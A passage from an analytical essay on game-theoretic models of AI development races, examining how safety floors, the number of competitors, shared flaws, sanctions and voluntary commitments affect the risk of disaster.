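How high a floor must be to matter depends on how careful the teams would have been without it. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 5 and no information, a floor of 0.4 has no effect until there are thirteen teams. A floor of 0.9 takes effect at six teams, where it lowers the risk from 17% to 10%. To find the lowest useful floor, a regulator would need to know the enmity and the capability range, and nobody knows how to measure either for real companies.

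In the model, the regulator could avoid this problem by setting the floor at 1. A common floor takes the same number of points from every team it holds back, and the most capable team still wins, so no team is worse off. With ten teams, no information and an enmity of 1, each team's expected payoff rises from 0.01 without a floor to 0.04 with a floor of 0.4, and to 0.1 with a floor of 1, which is as much as the teams could get by drawing lots. All ten should therefore favor the strictest floor.

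This is too good to be true, because only the order in which teams finish matters in the 2013 model, so they lose nothing if they all finish ten years later. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, analyses a race in which delay does have a downside. Two firms improve their systems over time and decide when to release them. A better system is more profitable and less harmful, but profits lose value the longer a firm waits, and the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market.

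In Qi's simplest example, quality rises from 0 towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of 100% a year, future profits lose value at 10% a year, and the first firm to release gets 60% of the market. A monopolist would wait until quality reached 0.91. Two rivals would release at 0.51, because each fears the other will go first. If a regulator bans releases below 0.8, both firms release as soon as they reach it, because waiting longer would mean giving up the larger share of the market.

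The firms thus end up exactly at the floor, like the teams without information in the 2013 model. But here a floor can be too high. Qi finds that raising the standard improves welfare only up to the socially best release date, after which further delay does more harm than good. This is weak support, since the paper is a preliminary draft without peer review and wrongly describes the 2013 model as a game with two players and two choices. Still, the basic point hardly depends on the details, because a regulator who cares about both the benefits and the dangers of AI would have to weigh them against each other, and the 2013 model can't be used for that.

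### A floor that covers only some teams

A floor that doesn't apply to every team can increase the risk of disaster. In the public race with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, if the floor of 0.4 applies only to the leader, the leader's score can be no higher than 0.4. The weaker team beats that score with a safety level of just under 0.1 and wins, which raises the risk from 70% to 90%.

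If the floor applies only to the runner-up, the risk falls to 30%, the same as when it applies to both teams, because the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7 anyway once its rival can't undercut it. In a public race, then, the floor reduces risk by restraining the team that is behind. A rule that covers only the most advanced companies, on the grounds that their systems are the most dangerous, would leave out the competitors whose restraint matters most.

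Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, also find that a partial floor can backfire. Their model has two players who work together more than they compete. One develops a general-purpose AI system, and the other, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both, with strict penalties for breaking it. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. Neither player is racing to finish first, so these results can't confirm the figures above, but they are another reason to consider whom a floor covers before considering its height.

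### If luck plays a part, or losing matters less

The large benefit of a floor in a public race depends on the leader being certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect who wins, and their rule for deciding the winner can be combined with a floor. At a decisiveness of 10, a team with a lead of a tenth of a point wins 73% of the time. With that decisiveness, the same two capabilities, an enmity of 1 and no floor, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.35 and the runner-up chooses 0.14. The risk is 71%, about the same as in a race without luck.

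A safety floor of 0.4 now lowers the risk only to 48%, compared with 30% when the leader is sure to win. The leader no longer uses its whole lead for safety, because it would then lose half the time. It chooses a safety level of 0.55 instead and wins 82% of the time. When it loses, a team at the floor wins.

Luck also makes teams more careful without any rule, so a low floor may never affect their choices. In the earlier example of equally capable competitors, the safety level never fell below 0.25, so a floor of 0.2 would have no effect. A floor of 0.4 would raise their safety level when there are three or more competitors.

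Lower enmity has a similar effect. In the earlier example of the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues analyse, five firms cut the risk from 83% to 70% by pledging half of any winnings. A floor of 0.4 on its own cuts it to 43%, and adding the pledge lowers it by less than a further tenth of a percentage point, because the floor already stops the runner-up from taking the risks that the pledge would discourage. The pledge would still help if it were large enough to make firms choose safety levels well above the floor.

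Both measures work in the 2013 model because each team makes a single choice about safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Faster progress on safety makes it easier for them to hold back together. But when the hazard rises linearly, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. This result concerns the pace of safety progress rather than a minimum that a regulator enforces.

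### If the losers' systems matter too

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that two states take less care when the loser's safety also counts towards the outcome. With enmity and μ both at 1, no information, equal weights and no luck, each state chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5. A floor of 0.4 would therefore make both states raise their safety levels, although it made no difference to two teams in the first table. Overall safety in this version is an average of the two states' levels, so the floor would still cap the risk at 60%.

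The cap no longer holds if every team finishes a system and any one of them could cause a disaster. If the systems fail independently and all n teams are at the floor m, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − mⁿ. With a floor of 0.9, that is 19% for two teams and 65% for ten.

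## Do other models agree that more competitors mean more risk?

Other models don't all agree, and one economist, Polborn, has reached both answers. His *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) finds that a race is usually most dangerous with two players and becomes safer as more join. The paper he wrote a year later with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds that more firms mean more danger.

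The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whose safety level determines the outcome. In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety level matters. If the outcome depends on the least careful competitor instead, adding competitors can make the race safer. If every competitor's system can cause a disaster, adding competitors increases the risk even when nobody becomes less careful.

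### When the most reckless player decides

In Polborn's model, n players each develop a version of the same technology and choose how tightly to restrict it. For an AI system, a restriction could be a limit on what it may do without human approval. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond an unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe that hits every player. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

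If there is no catastrophe, one player wins a prize. The probability that a player with recklessness x wins is xᵅ divided by the sum of all the players' xᵅ. The exponent α sets how strongly extra recklessness raises a player's chance of winning. If one of two players is 10% more reckless than the other, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. The winner gets π, the losers get 0, and a catastrophe gives everyone −1, so π measures the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe.

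Polborn illustrates π with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who feared that the bomb might make the oceans explode. Compton first thought it would be better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which corresponds to a π of zero. He later accepted the project because a calculation put the chance at slightly less than three in a million.

All the players choose the same level of recklessness, even if some value the prize much more than others. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one can loosen its restrictions to match that player's without adding any risk, and it always does, because this improves its chance of winning. Only a player already at the highest level of recklessness has to weigh the prize against the danger, and the player that values the prize most sets the level for everyone.

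Suppose everyone is at the same level and this player considers becoming 1% more reckless. Its chance of winning would rise by α(1/n)(1 − 1/n) percentage points, and winning is worth π. But each 1% fall in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe costs it 1 + π/n, because it would lose its expected share of the prize as well as suffering the catastrophe. The gain and the loss balance when 1% more recklessness lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by P%, where

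P = απ(n − 1)/(n(n + π))

A higher P means more pressure to take risks. P is zero with one player, who has nobody to beat, so adding a second player always increases the danger. Adding another player to n existing ones raises P if π + n + 1 is greater than n², and lowers it if it is less. Going from two players to three therefore lowers P if π is below 1, which confirms Polborn's result that two is the worst number of players when the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe.

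For larger prizes, P is highest with three players if π is between 1 and 5, with four if it is between 5 and 11, and with five if it is between 11 and 19. A player with a π of 3 would accept a 75% chance of catastrophe for a 25% chance of winning, rather than survive and lose. Polborn points out that almost everyone would refuse even a coin toss between the prize and extinction. But he also lets the catastrophe represent less extreme harms, such as the sudden loss of most traditional jobs, and a company might value winning more than it fears those.

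### How much safer do extra players make it?

Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in direct proportion to recklessness. The condition above then gives a catastrophe risk of P/(1 + P). When π is 0.1 and α is 30, the risk is 42% with two players and 21% with ten.

However, the figure for ten players is too low, because the condition rules out only small increases in recklessness. Suppose ten players are at a level that carries a 21% risk of catastrophe. If one of them becomes 10% more reckless, its chance of winning jumps from 10% to 66%, while the risk rises only to 23%. That player benefits even though the prize is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Polborn also gives a complete condition that covers large increases. The table shows the lowest risk at which, under this condition, no player wants to become more reckless, assuming that full recklessness would be riskier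 still.

| Number of players | π = 0.1, α = 3 | π = 0.1, α = 30 | π = 3, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% | 47% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% | 47% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% | 38% |

Risk is still highest with two players in the first two columns, but when a small advantage is decisive, extra players reduce it much less than Polborn's formula implies. In the middle column, the tenfold increase in α matters far more than the number of players.

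These are also the best outcomes available. Full recklessness is always an equilibrium, because a single player that held back would reduce its chance of winning and make no one safer. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium because players would naturally try to coordinate on it, and would reach it if they moved one after another. Players who distrust each other might fail to coordinate on it.

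A shared cap on recklessness works like a safety floor. For example, a cap that limits the risk of catastrophe to 10% corresponds to a floor of 0.9. In the second and third columns, every player is as reckless as the cap allows, so the risk is 10% with two, three, five or ten players. In the first column, the players are already more careful than the cap requires, and the risk still falls as more join. The cap is useful even there, because it limits the risk to 10% if the players fail to coordinate.

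In the 2013 model, a floor that covered only the leader could increase the risk. A partial cap does less harm in Polborn's model. With a π of 0.1 and an α of 30, a player exempt from the 10% cap would choose a risk of about 11% against one rival and 12% against nine. Slightly exceeding the cap already makes that player the likely winner, so taking more risk would endanger it for little benefit.

### Why extra competitors have opposite effects

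In the version of the 2013 model that allows for luck, a small cut in safety raises a competitor's chance of winning in proportion to (1/n)(1 − 1/n) for n competitors. A small increase in recklessness does the same in Polborn's model, so the contest doesn't explain the reversal. Both gains fall by 64% from two competitors to ten, because it is harder to get ahead of nine rivals than one.

The models differ in how much harm a team can expect from cutting corners. In the 2013 model, a team's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and its chance of winning falls by 80%, from a half to a tenth. The expected harm therefore shrinks faster than the benefit. In Polborn's model, a reckless player can cause a catastrophe whether or not it would have won. With a π of 0.1, the harm from a lower chance of survival falls only from 1.05 to 1.01, so the shrinking benefit matters more.

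Which model better fits AI development depends on when a disaster can happen. The 2013 model fits better if a company can cause one only by finishing first. Polborn's model fits better if a company that is behind can cause one during training or testing, because that company then has to take its own carelessness seriously. But Polborn also makes a strong assumption that favours his conclusion. He assumes that the same threshold applies to every company, so ten equally reckless companies are no more dangerous than one of them alone.

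The two models also lead to different advice for a careful company. In Polborn's model, if a company withdraws from a three-player race, the remaining two become slightly more reckless, at least when the prize is small. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that can credibly commit to going more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too.

### When competitors share a fixed pool of resources

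Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide a budget between speed and safety, and compare industries with the same total resources. When more firms share those resources, AGI arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to lead to what they call doom.

They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms still race.

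An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 400 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 25%. Building AGI is then worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400 = −25 to the winner, so a firm with no rivals wouldn't build it. But if nine rivals are going to build it anyway, a tenth firm has an expected payoff of −100 if it stays out. Joining gives it a one-in-ten chance of a prize with an expected value of 75, which raises its expected payoff to −92.5. The expected loss from doom is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the decision. Dziuda gave the Harris School of Public Policy much the same explanation, saying that since the firms would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, they "may as well participate".

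In *The Suicide Region*, Tan addresses a similar puzzle about states. Standard investment theory predicts that a government facing great uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models this as a race to act before a rival does.

In the example, a safety floor above 0.8 would make AGI worth building again, because the expected gain would exceed the expected loss from doom. The firms would race with or without such a floor, but without it, each of them should hope that AGI is never built.

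A spending floor may not work as well when the industry's total resources are fixed. Suppose an industry has 100 units of computing power, split equally among its firms, and each firm must devote 30% of its share to safety. Two firms would each spend 15 units on safety, while ten would each spend 3. If a system's safety depends on how much its developer spends on safety, the ten firms would build less safe systems even if they all complied. A floor of 15 units per firm would avoid this, but each of the ten firms has only 10 units, so some would have to merge or leave. The firms could also share their safety research, so that each could use all of it.

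Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Restricting computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could increase the risk in an industry with only a few firms.

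### When every system can cause a disaster

So far, the outcome has depended on one competitor's safety. If any competitor's system can cause a disaster, the exposure effect also applies. With n systems that fail independently, a safety floor of m caps the risk only at 1 − mⁿ. For a floor of 0.99, that cap is 2.0% with two systems, 4.9% with five and 9.6% with ten.

Without a minimum safety level, the teams also race. This happens, for example, in the no-information version of the 2013 model, with enmity and μ both set to 1, if any team's system can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. A team then benefits only if it wins and no system fails. It can't change its rivals' safety levels, so it faces the same choice as in the original model and sets its own at 1/n. The risk of disaster is 1 − 0.5² = 75% with two teams and 96% with three.

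The outcome could also depend on average safety, as in the two-state version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where the loser's safety also counts. For n teams with the same settings, the safety level falls to 1/n², which is 0.25 for two teams and 0.01 for ten. Safety falls less when the teams are less hostile, because each then values the safety it provides to a rival that wins. With two states and an enmity of 0.5, sharing responsibility equally lowers their safety levels by a quarter instead of a half, if they weren't already taking full precautions.

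The next table compares the four cases. Each cell shows the risk with two competitors and then with ten. The second row uses Polborn's example with π = 0.1 and α = 30, and the other rows use the no-information race with enmity and μ at 1.

| Whose safety decides | No floor | Floor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's | 50% → 90% | 10% → 10% |
| The most reckless player's | 42% → 34% | 10% → 10% |
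| The average of everyone's | 75% → 99% | 10% → 10% |
| Everyone's, with independent failures | 75% → almost 100% | 19% → 65% |

In all four cases, the floor stops extra competitors from changing how careful the others are. In the first three, the risk therefore doesn't depend on the number of competitors. In the last, the risk more than triples when the number of competitors rises from two to ten, even though each one is just as safe.

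To keep the total risk constant in the last case, a regulator would have to raise the minimum safety level whenever a new competitor finished a system. Two systems with a safety level of 0.99 carry a total risk of 2.0%. For ten systems to carry the same total risk, each would need a safety level of 0.998, making it about a fifth as dangerous. In practice, a regulator would struggle to tell these two levels apart, and a company that had met the old standard would have to meet a stricter one because another company had entered the market.

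The number of companies may also be the wrong value for n. If one company releases several systems that could each cause a disaster, each system counts toward n. A single flaw could affect ten companies at once if they all build products on the same underlying model.

### When systems share the same flaws

The formula 1 − mⁿ assumes that AI systems fail independently, but they may not. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, note that developers adapt many systems from a few large general-purpose models, called foundation models, so nearly all these systems may inherit the same problems.

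If all the systems have the same flaws, either all of them fail or none do, so with a safety level of 0.99 the chance of disaster is 1% for any number of systems. Polborn's common threshold is an example. In an intermediate case, half of each system's 1% risk comes from a flaw they all share and half from independent flaws.

| Number of systems | Independent flaws | Half the risk shared | All of it shared |
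|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1.0% |

Shared flaws reduce the exposure effect, and would remove it if the systems were identical. They also make a failure larger, because every system may fail at once. With hospital or banking software, for example, ten simultaneous failures could be far worse than ten separate ones, because no working alternative would be left. Simultaneous failure hardly matters for a disaster that ends humanity, since one failure is enough to cause it.

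Similarity between technologies can also change how companies behave. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and decide later. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, but a firm withdraws its product if it turns out to be unsafe. In this model, the firms are more likely to rush to release when their technologies are more closely related.

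This happens because a head start is most valuable when the rival also has a safe product and would otherwise take an equal share. If each product has a 90% chance of being safe and the two are unrelated, both are safe 81% of the time. If they have the same flaws, both are safe 90% of the time. So similarity, which weakens the exposure effect, can also make the firms less careful. A minimum safety level that requires enough testing before release would stop this rush, but the smaller exposure effect would remain.

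But Choi and colleagues also find a case in which firms release their products too slowly. If the technologies are identical and testing isn't very accurate, each firm may wait for the other to release its product and reveal whether the technology is safe. This reasoning applies only to harms that a company can stop by withdrawing its product, so it doesn't cover a disaster that nobody survives.

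A safety floor could make systems more alike. If every company has to pass the same test, they may all fix the problems it detects and miss the ones it doesn't. The calculation that assumes independent failures would then overstate the risk of at least one disaster, but a regulator would have no second approach to fall back on if the test were wrong.

### How close the competitors are

Even with the same number of competitors, the risk can vary greatly depending on how far ahead the leader is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, as in the 2013 model, a race between two states is most dangerous when they are equally capable, if capabilities are public and small leads are decisive.

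The researchers compare this with the space race. President Eisenhower gave little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, in contrast, developed nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s. Its rivals didn't know how far it had got, so they didn't speed up in response. Like the researchers' other historical cases, these illustrate the argument but don't test it.

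In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a close race can instead be the safer one. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. If one state wins safely, the other gets −e, where e is enmity.

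A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it takes risks, so it waits. A state that is only somewhat behind and hates losing may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it has a fair chance of winning without the gamble, and the risk falls. Stafford and colleagues compare this with the end of a running race, where a runner who is slightly behind has more reason to cheat than one who is level with the leader.

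The two results differ partly because Emery-Xu and colleagues let each state choose only once, so it can't wait and learn. In the other model, the chance to wait and learn is what makes catching up reassuring. Both models have only two competitors, so neither can show what effect a third would have. Still, a new entrant might increase the danger by drawing level with the leader, or by joining the race just far enough behind to be tempted to gamble. A regulator can't tell which of these is happening from the number of competitors alone.

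Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In their examples, an attempt with the better-understood version has a 5% chance of disaster, and they vary the danger of the most powerful version. The overall risk is lowest when that danger is very low or very high. States avoid the most powerful version when it is very dangerous. If the danger falls somewhat, they start to use that version, and the added use can outweigh the improvement in safety. This is more of a problem when enmity is low, because hostile states would have used the dangerous version anyway.

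A safety floor avoids this problem if it bans any version that is too dangerous. A safety improvement that makes a risky version more attractive would then have no effect on behaviour until the version was safe enough to pass. The floor would also restrain the frustrated runner-up, whose gamble is the main source of danger when enmity is high.

### When the number of competitors isn't fixed

All these comparisons take the number of competitors as given, but companies decide whether to compete. They also have to pay for research whether or not they win, which makes the race what economists call an all-pay contest.

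Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, taking part costs 10, and every competitor is equally likely to win. At most ten companies can then expect to cover their costs. If one company instead wins 70% of the time, its rivals share an expected 30, which is enough for only three of them. A large lead can therefore keep the number of competitors down without a rule limiting it.

A floor can also reduce the number of competitors by making it more expensive to compete. If meeting the floor raises the cost from 10 to 20, only five of the ten equal companies can afford to take part. If each system has a safety level of 0.99 and failures are independent, the risk then falls from 9.6% to 4.9%, even though the remaining systems are no safer.

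This reduction depends on the losers earning nothing. If every company that finishes a system can also earn 10 from selling it, all ten can profitably take part again, and the risk returns to 9.6%. When a market supports many profitable systems, companies have less reason to rush, but more of them have a reason to take part. A floor is then least likely to limit the number of systems that could fail.

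## What do evolutionary models say about when a floor is needed?

In the 2013 model, a strict floor has no downside because teams lose nothing by finishing late. Evolutionary models give speed a value, so they can show where a floor does harm and where it helps. Competitors in these models copy whichever strategy earns more, rather than calculating their best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, introduced the race model that much of this work uses. They find that a rule against unsafe development is useful only in a middle range of risk, and that this range grows with the number of competitors.

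### The rules of the race

In each round, each team chooses one of two actions. SAFE costs c and moves the team forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward v steps, where v is greater than 1. A team that always chooses SAFE finishes in W rounds, and one that always chooses UNSAFE finishes in W/v rounds. In every round, the teams share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a much larger prize, B, and teams that tie split it.

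An unsafe team runs two risks. The first is a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. This happens with probability p_r if the team never takes precautions, and half that if it skips them in half the rounds. The second is being found out, which happens with probability p_fo in each unsafe round and leaves the team with no market earnings for that round. In the terms of the 2013 model, a team that is always safe has a safety level of 1, and one that is always unsafe has a level of 1 − p_r.

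Han and colleagues model a population of 100 such teams that race in pairs. From time to time, a team compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. It switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other team earns and β sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. With a β of 0.1, a team copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%. Teams also occasionally try a strategy at random. The three strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. In the main example, c is 1, b is 4, B is 10,000 and v is 1.5.

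### Three zones in a short race

If W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round of a safe race and the market only 4, so the prize almost entirely determines a team's earnings. Ignoring the market, a team's average earnings per round, in multiples of B/W, are as follows.

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | (1 − p_r)v | (1 − p_r)v/2 |

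Two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones if (1 − p_r)v is greater than 1, which means that

p_r < 1 − 1/v

To see which strategy spreads, suppose that half the teams are safe and half are unsafe, so that a team meets each kind equally often. Safe teams earn more if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r)v + (1 − p_r)v/2, which means that

p_r > 1 − 1/(3v)

With a v of 1.5, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call setback risks below 0.33 the innovation zone, where unsafe development spreads and also earns the teams more. Risks above 0.78 are in the compliance zone, where safe development spreads without any rule. Risks between the two limits are in the dilemma zone, where all the teams would earn more by being safe, but unsafe development spreads. At a setback risk of 0.6, for example, two safe teams earn 0.5 each and two unsafe teams earn 0.3 each, but an unsafe team earns 0.6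 against a safe one. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the careful and hasty projects.

The more time a team can save by cutting corners, the higher and closer together the limits of the dilemma zone are. With a v of 3, the zone runs only from 0.67 to 0.89.

The conditional strategy does not change these limits. The threat of retaliation deters defection in many repeated games, but in a short race retaliation comes too late, because the unsafe team gains a lead in the first round and keeps it to the end.

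Even in the compliance zone, safe development may not spread immediately. At a setback risk of 0.9, a lone safe team among unsafe ones earns less than the others because it never wins. Safe teams earn more than unsafe ones only once they make up about 18% of the population. Random experimentation will eventually take the population past this point, but a floor would do so immediately.

The innovation zone exists only because Han and colleagues measure earnings per round. Two unsafe teams win the same prize as two safe ones, but sooner, which is worth a lot if they can go straight on to another race. If there is only one race and the teams care about their total earnings, safe development is better for them at any risk above zero. The dilemma zone then covers risks from 0 to 0.67, whatever the speed.

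### What more competitors change

Han and colleagues also analyse races between N teams. If all are safe, each gets 1/N of the prize, and if all are unsafe, each gets the same share v times as fast but keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. N cancels out of this comparison, so the lower limit of the dilemma zone stays at 1 − 1/v.

The upper limit rises. A safe team wins a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too. An unsafe team always wins a share, which is the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, and so on. Giving each possible mix of rivals equal weight, safe development earns more if

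1/N > (1 − p_r)v(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

The upper limit of the dilemma zone is 1 − 1/(vN·H_N), where H_N is the sum in the last bracket. With two teams, H_N is 1.5, which gives the earlier limit of 1 − 1/(3v). With five teams and v = 1.5, the limit is 0.94, the same figure Han and colleagues report.

| Number of teams | Dilemma zone (v = 1.5) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
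| 10 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

The paper's main text says that the compliance zone disappears when more teams race, but under the paper's formula the zone shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

In this model, adding a team either switches the industry from safe to unsafe development or has no effect. At a setback risk of 0.6, unsafe development already spreads with two teams, so a third makes no difference. At a risk of 0.9, safe development spreads with two or three teams, but unsafe development spreads with four, because safe development then requires a risk above 0.92. A regulator watching that industry would see no decline in safety when the third team joined, and so would have no warning of the switch when the fourth joined.

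### What a floor does in each zone

Any floor above 1 − p_r rules out a strategy of constant UNSAFE play, and a floor of 1 removes the UNSAFE action. Every team is then safe, no team suffers a setback, and the number of teams no longer affects the risk. The effect on the teams' earnings depends on the zone. The table again uses v = 1.5 and sets each team's earnings under the floor at 1.

| Setback risk | Earnings if all are unsafe | What spreads with two teams | What spreads with five teams |
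|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | Safe | Unsafe |

At a risk of 0.1, the safety floor lowers the teams' earnings by about a quarter, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. At 0.6, it raises earnings by two thirds. At 0.9, it is redundant with two teams but very valuable with five.

To avoid over-regulation, a regulator has to know which zone the race is in. Han (2023) points out in *Evolutionary game theory* that the necessary data on risk and speed are usually missing early in a technology's development, when regulation would be easiest.

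However, when v is 1.5, leaving out a necessary floor can do more harm than imposing an unnecessary one. An unnecessary floor reduces the teams' earnings by at most a third, while leaving out a necessary one can reduce them by up to 67% with two teams and 91% with five. A regulator unsure of the zone would therefore have more reason to impose a floor as the number of teams grew. If unsafe development were five times as fast as safe development, an unnecessary floor could reduce earnings by up to 80%, which would weaken the case for a precautionary floor.

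### When the prize is far away

If W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so earnings from the market determine the outcome. Two safe teams then earn 1 each per round, which is half of the market minus the cost of precautions. Two unsafe teams earn 2 each if nobody finds them out, so they do better than two safe teams as long as the risk of a setback is below 0.5. Speed doesn't affect this limit, because two equally fast teams split the market evenly.

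Retaliation works in a long race because losing one round out of a million hardly matters. Han and colleagues find that conditionally safe teams spread whenever the setback risk is above 0.25. When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, the teams would earn more if they were less careful, so Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range.

This conclusion depends partly on the payoff table giving a conditionally safe team no risk of a setback against an unsafe one, even though it plays UNSAFE in every round but the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, it would spread only when that risk was above 0.5, and the mismatch would disappear. Han and colleagues get the same limit of 0.5 in a variant where an unsafe team's setback harms its rival equally.

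Monitoring can also make teams too careful by this measure. If each unsafe round has a 50% chance of exposure, always-safe teams spread at any level of risk, although two unsafe teams would still earn more than two safe teams below a risk of 0.33. In a short race, exposure has almost no effect, because an unsafe team caught in every round loses its market income but still wins the prize. A floor that relies on modest fines would fail in the same way.

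Extra competitors also make precautions harder to afford in a long race, because the teams split a market of the same size while each pays the full cost of its own precautions. If the market is worth 6 per round and precautions cost each team 1, two safe teams earn 2 each, five earn 0.2 each, and seven would lose money. With seven teams, a floor would drive some out, as in the earlier example of a floor that raises the cost of competing.

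### Sanctions and rewards from other teams

A floor needs a regulator, so Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, ask whether the teams could police each other instead, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. They return to the short race between two teams and add a strategy that is always safe and punishes unsafe rivals. After a rival plays UNSAFE, the punisher slows both the rival and itself.

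Suppose each side loses the same amount of speed, x. The punishing strategy then has the advantage over the unsafe one if

p_r > 1 − 1/(v + 2W/r)

where r is the number of rounds the race now lasts, (W − x)/(v − x). With no sanction this gives the usual upper limit of 0.78. An x of 0.75 lowers the limit to 0.67 and an x of 1.125 lowers it to 0.56. Once x reaches 1.5, neither team can finish, and the punishing strategy has the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

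Even very wasteful sanctions can work, whereas in most social dilemmas punishment succeeds only if the punisher loses little by it. But sanctions are less reliable than a floor. While everyone is safe, safe teams that never punish do as well as punishers, so they can replace the punishers by chance. Unsafe teams then exploit the safe ones until punishers return, and the cycle repeats.

Sanctions that slow the rival much more than the punisher cause a different problem. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from an unsafe rival, its speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the rival's falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher then wins the race, so its strategy can spread even where the risk is low and the teams would earn more by being unsafe. Sanctions of this strength over-regulate in much the same way as a floor.

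Rewards avoid this. A rewarding team is always safe and gives up some speed to make safe rivals faster, perhaps by lending them staff or sharing knowledge. If it gives up 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, rewarders have the advantage over unsafe teams when the risk is above 0.44. If the recipient gains only as much speed as the rewarder loses, the reward achieves nothing. Rewarders remain rare because other safe teams accept the help without returning it, but their presence makes it easier for safe development to replace unsafe development.

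In simulations with a v of 1.5, sanctions reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards did, except where rewards were expensive but highly effective. Rewards did no damage in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unclear and sanctions when it is clearly high. The simulations cover only pairs of teams, so they don't show whether either method would still work with more competitors.

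### Agreements that teams can refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that would work in every zone without anyone having to measure the risk. Before a race, each of two teams can promise to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both promise, and a team that then breaks it risks being slowed down as punishment. A team that refuses to promise can be unsafe without being punished.

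The simulations included teams that promised to be safe and kept their word, teams that promised and cheated, and teams that refused to promise. At low risk, teams that refused and were openly unsafe took over. At moderate risk, teams that kept their promise and punished cheats won. At high risk, most teams were safe without promising anything. At each risk level, the outcome was the one that earned the teams the most.

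The committed teams succeed because they develop safely only against other teams that sign. Against a team that refuses, they develop unsafely too, so the refuser gains no lead. Two teams that sign earn 1/2 each, and any other honest pair earns (1 − p_r)v/2 each. If signing does not itself reduce a team's payoff, teams do better by signing whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/v, the same threshold above which safe development is better for both.

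Safety promises work only if teams that break them are punished effectively. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Punishment by an outside institution instead of the rival can give similar results. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that sanctions on all unsafe teams reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone but also suppress it in the innovation zone. Sanctions on broken promises largely avoid that side effect.

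The 2021 model has only two teams in each race. If an agreement among N teams needed everyone's signature, signing would still be the better choice above 1 − 1/v, since any refusal would leave all of them unsafe. But complete agreement would be rarer with more teams. If each team signs with a probability of 90%, two teams reach an agreement 81% of the time and ten teams only 35%. An enforced floor doesn't have this weakness. The agreement also depends on careful teams being willing to race recklessly against any team that refuses, which is a dangerous promise if a setback could harm everyone.

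### When some teams have many more rivals

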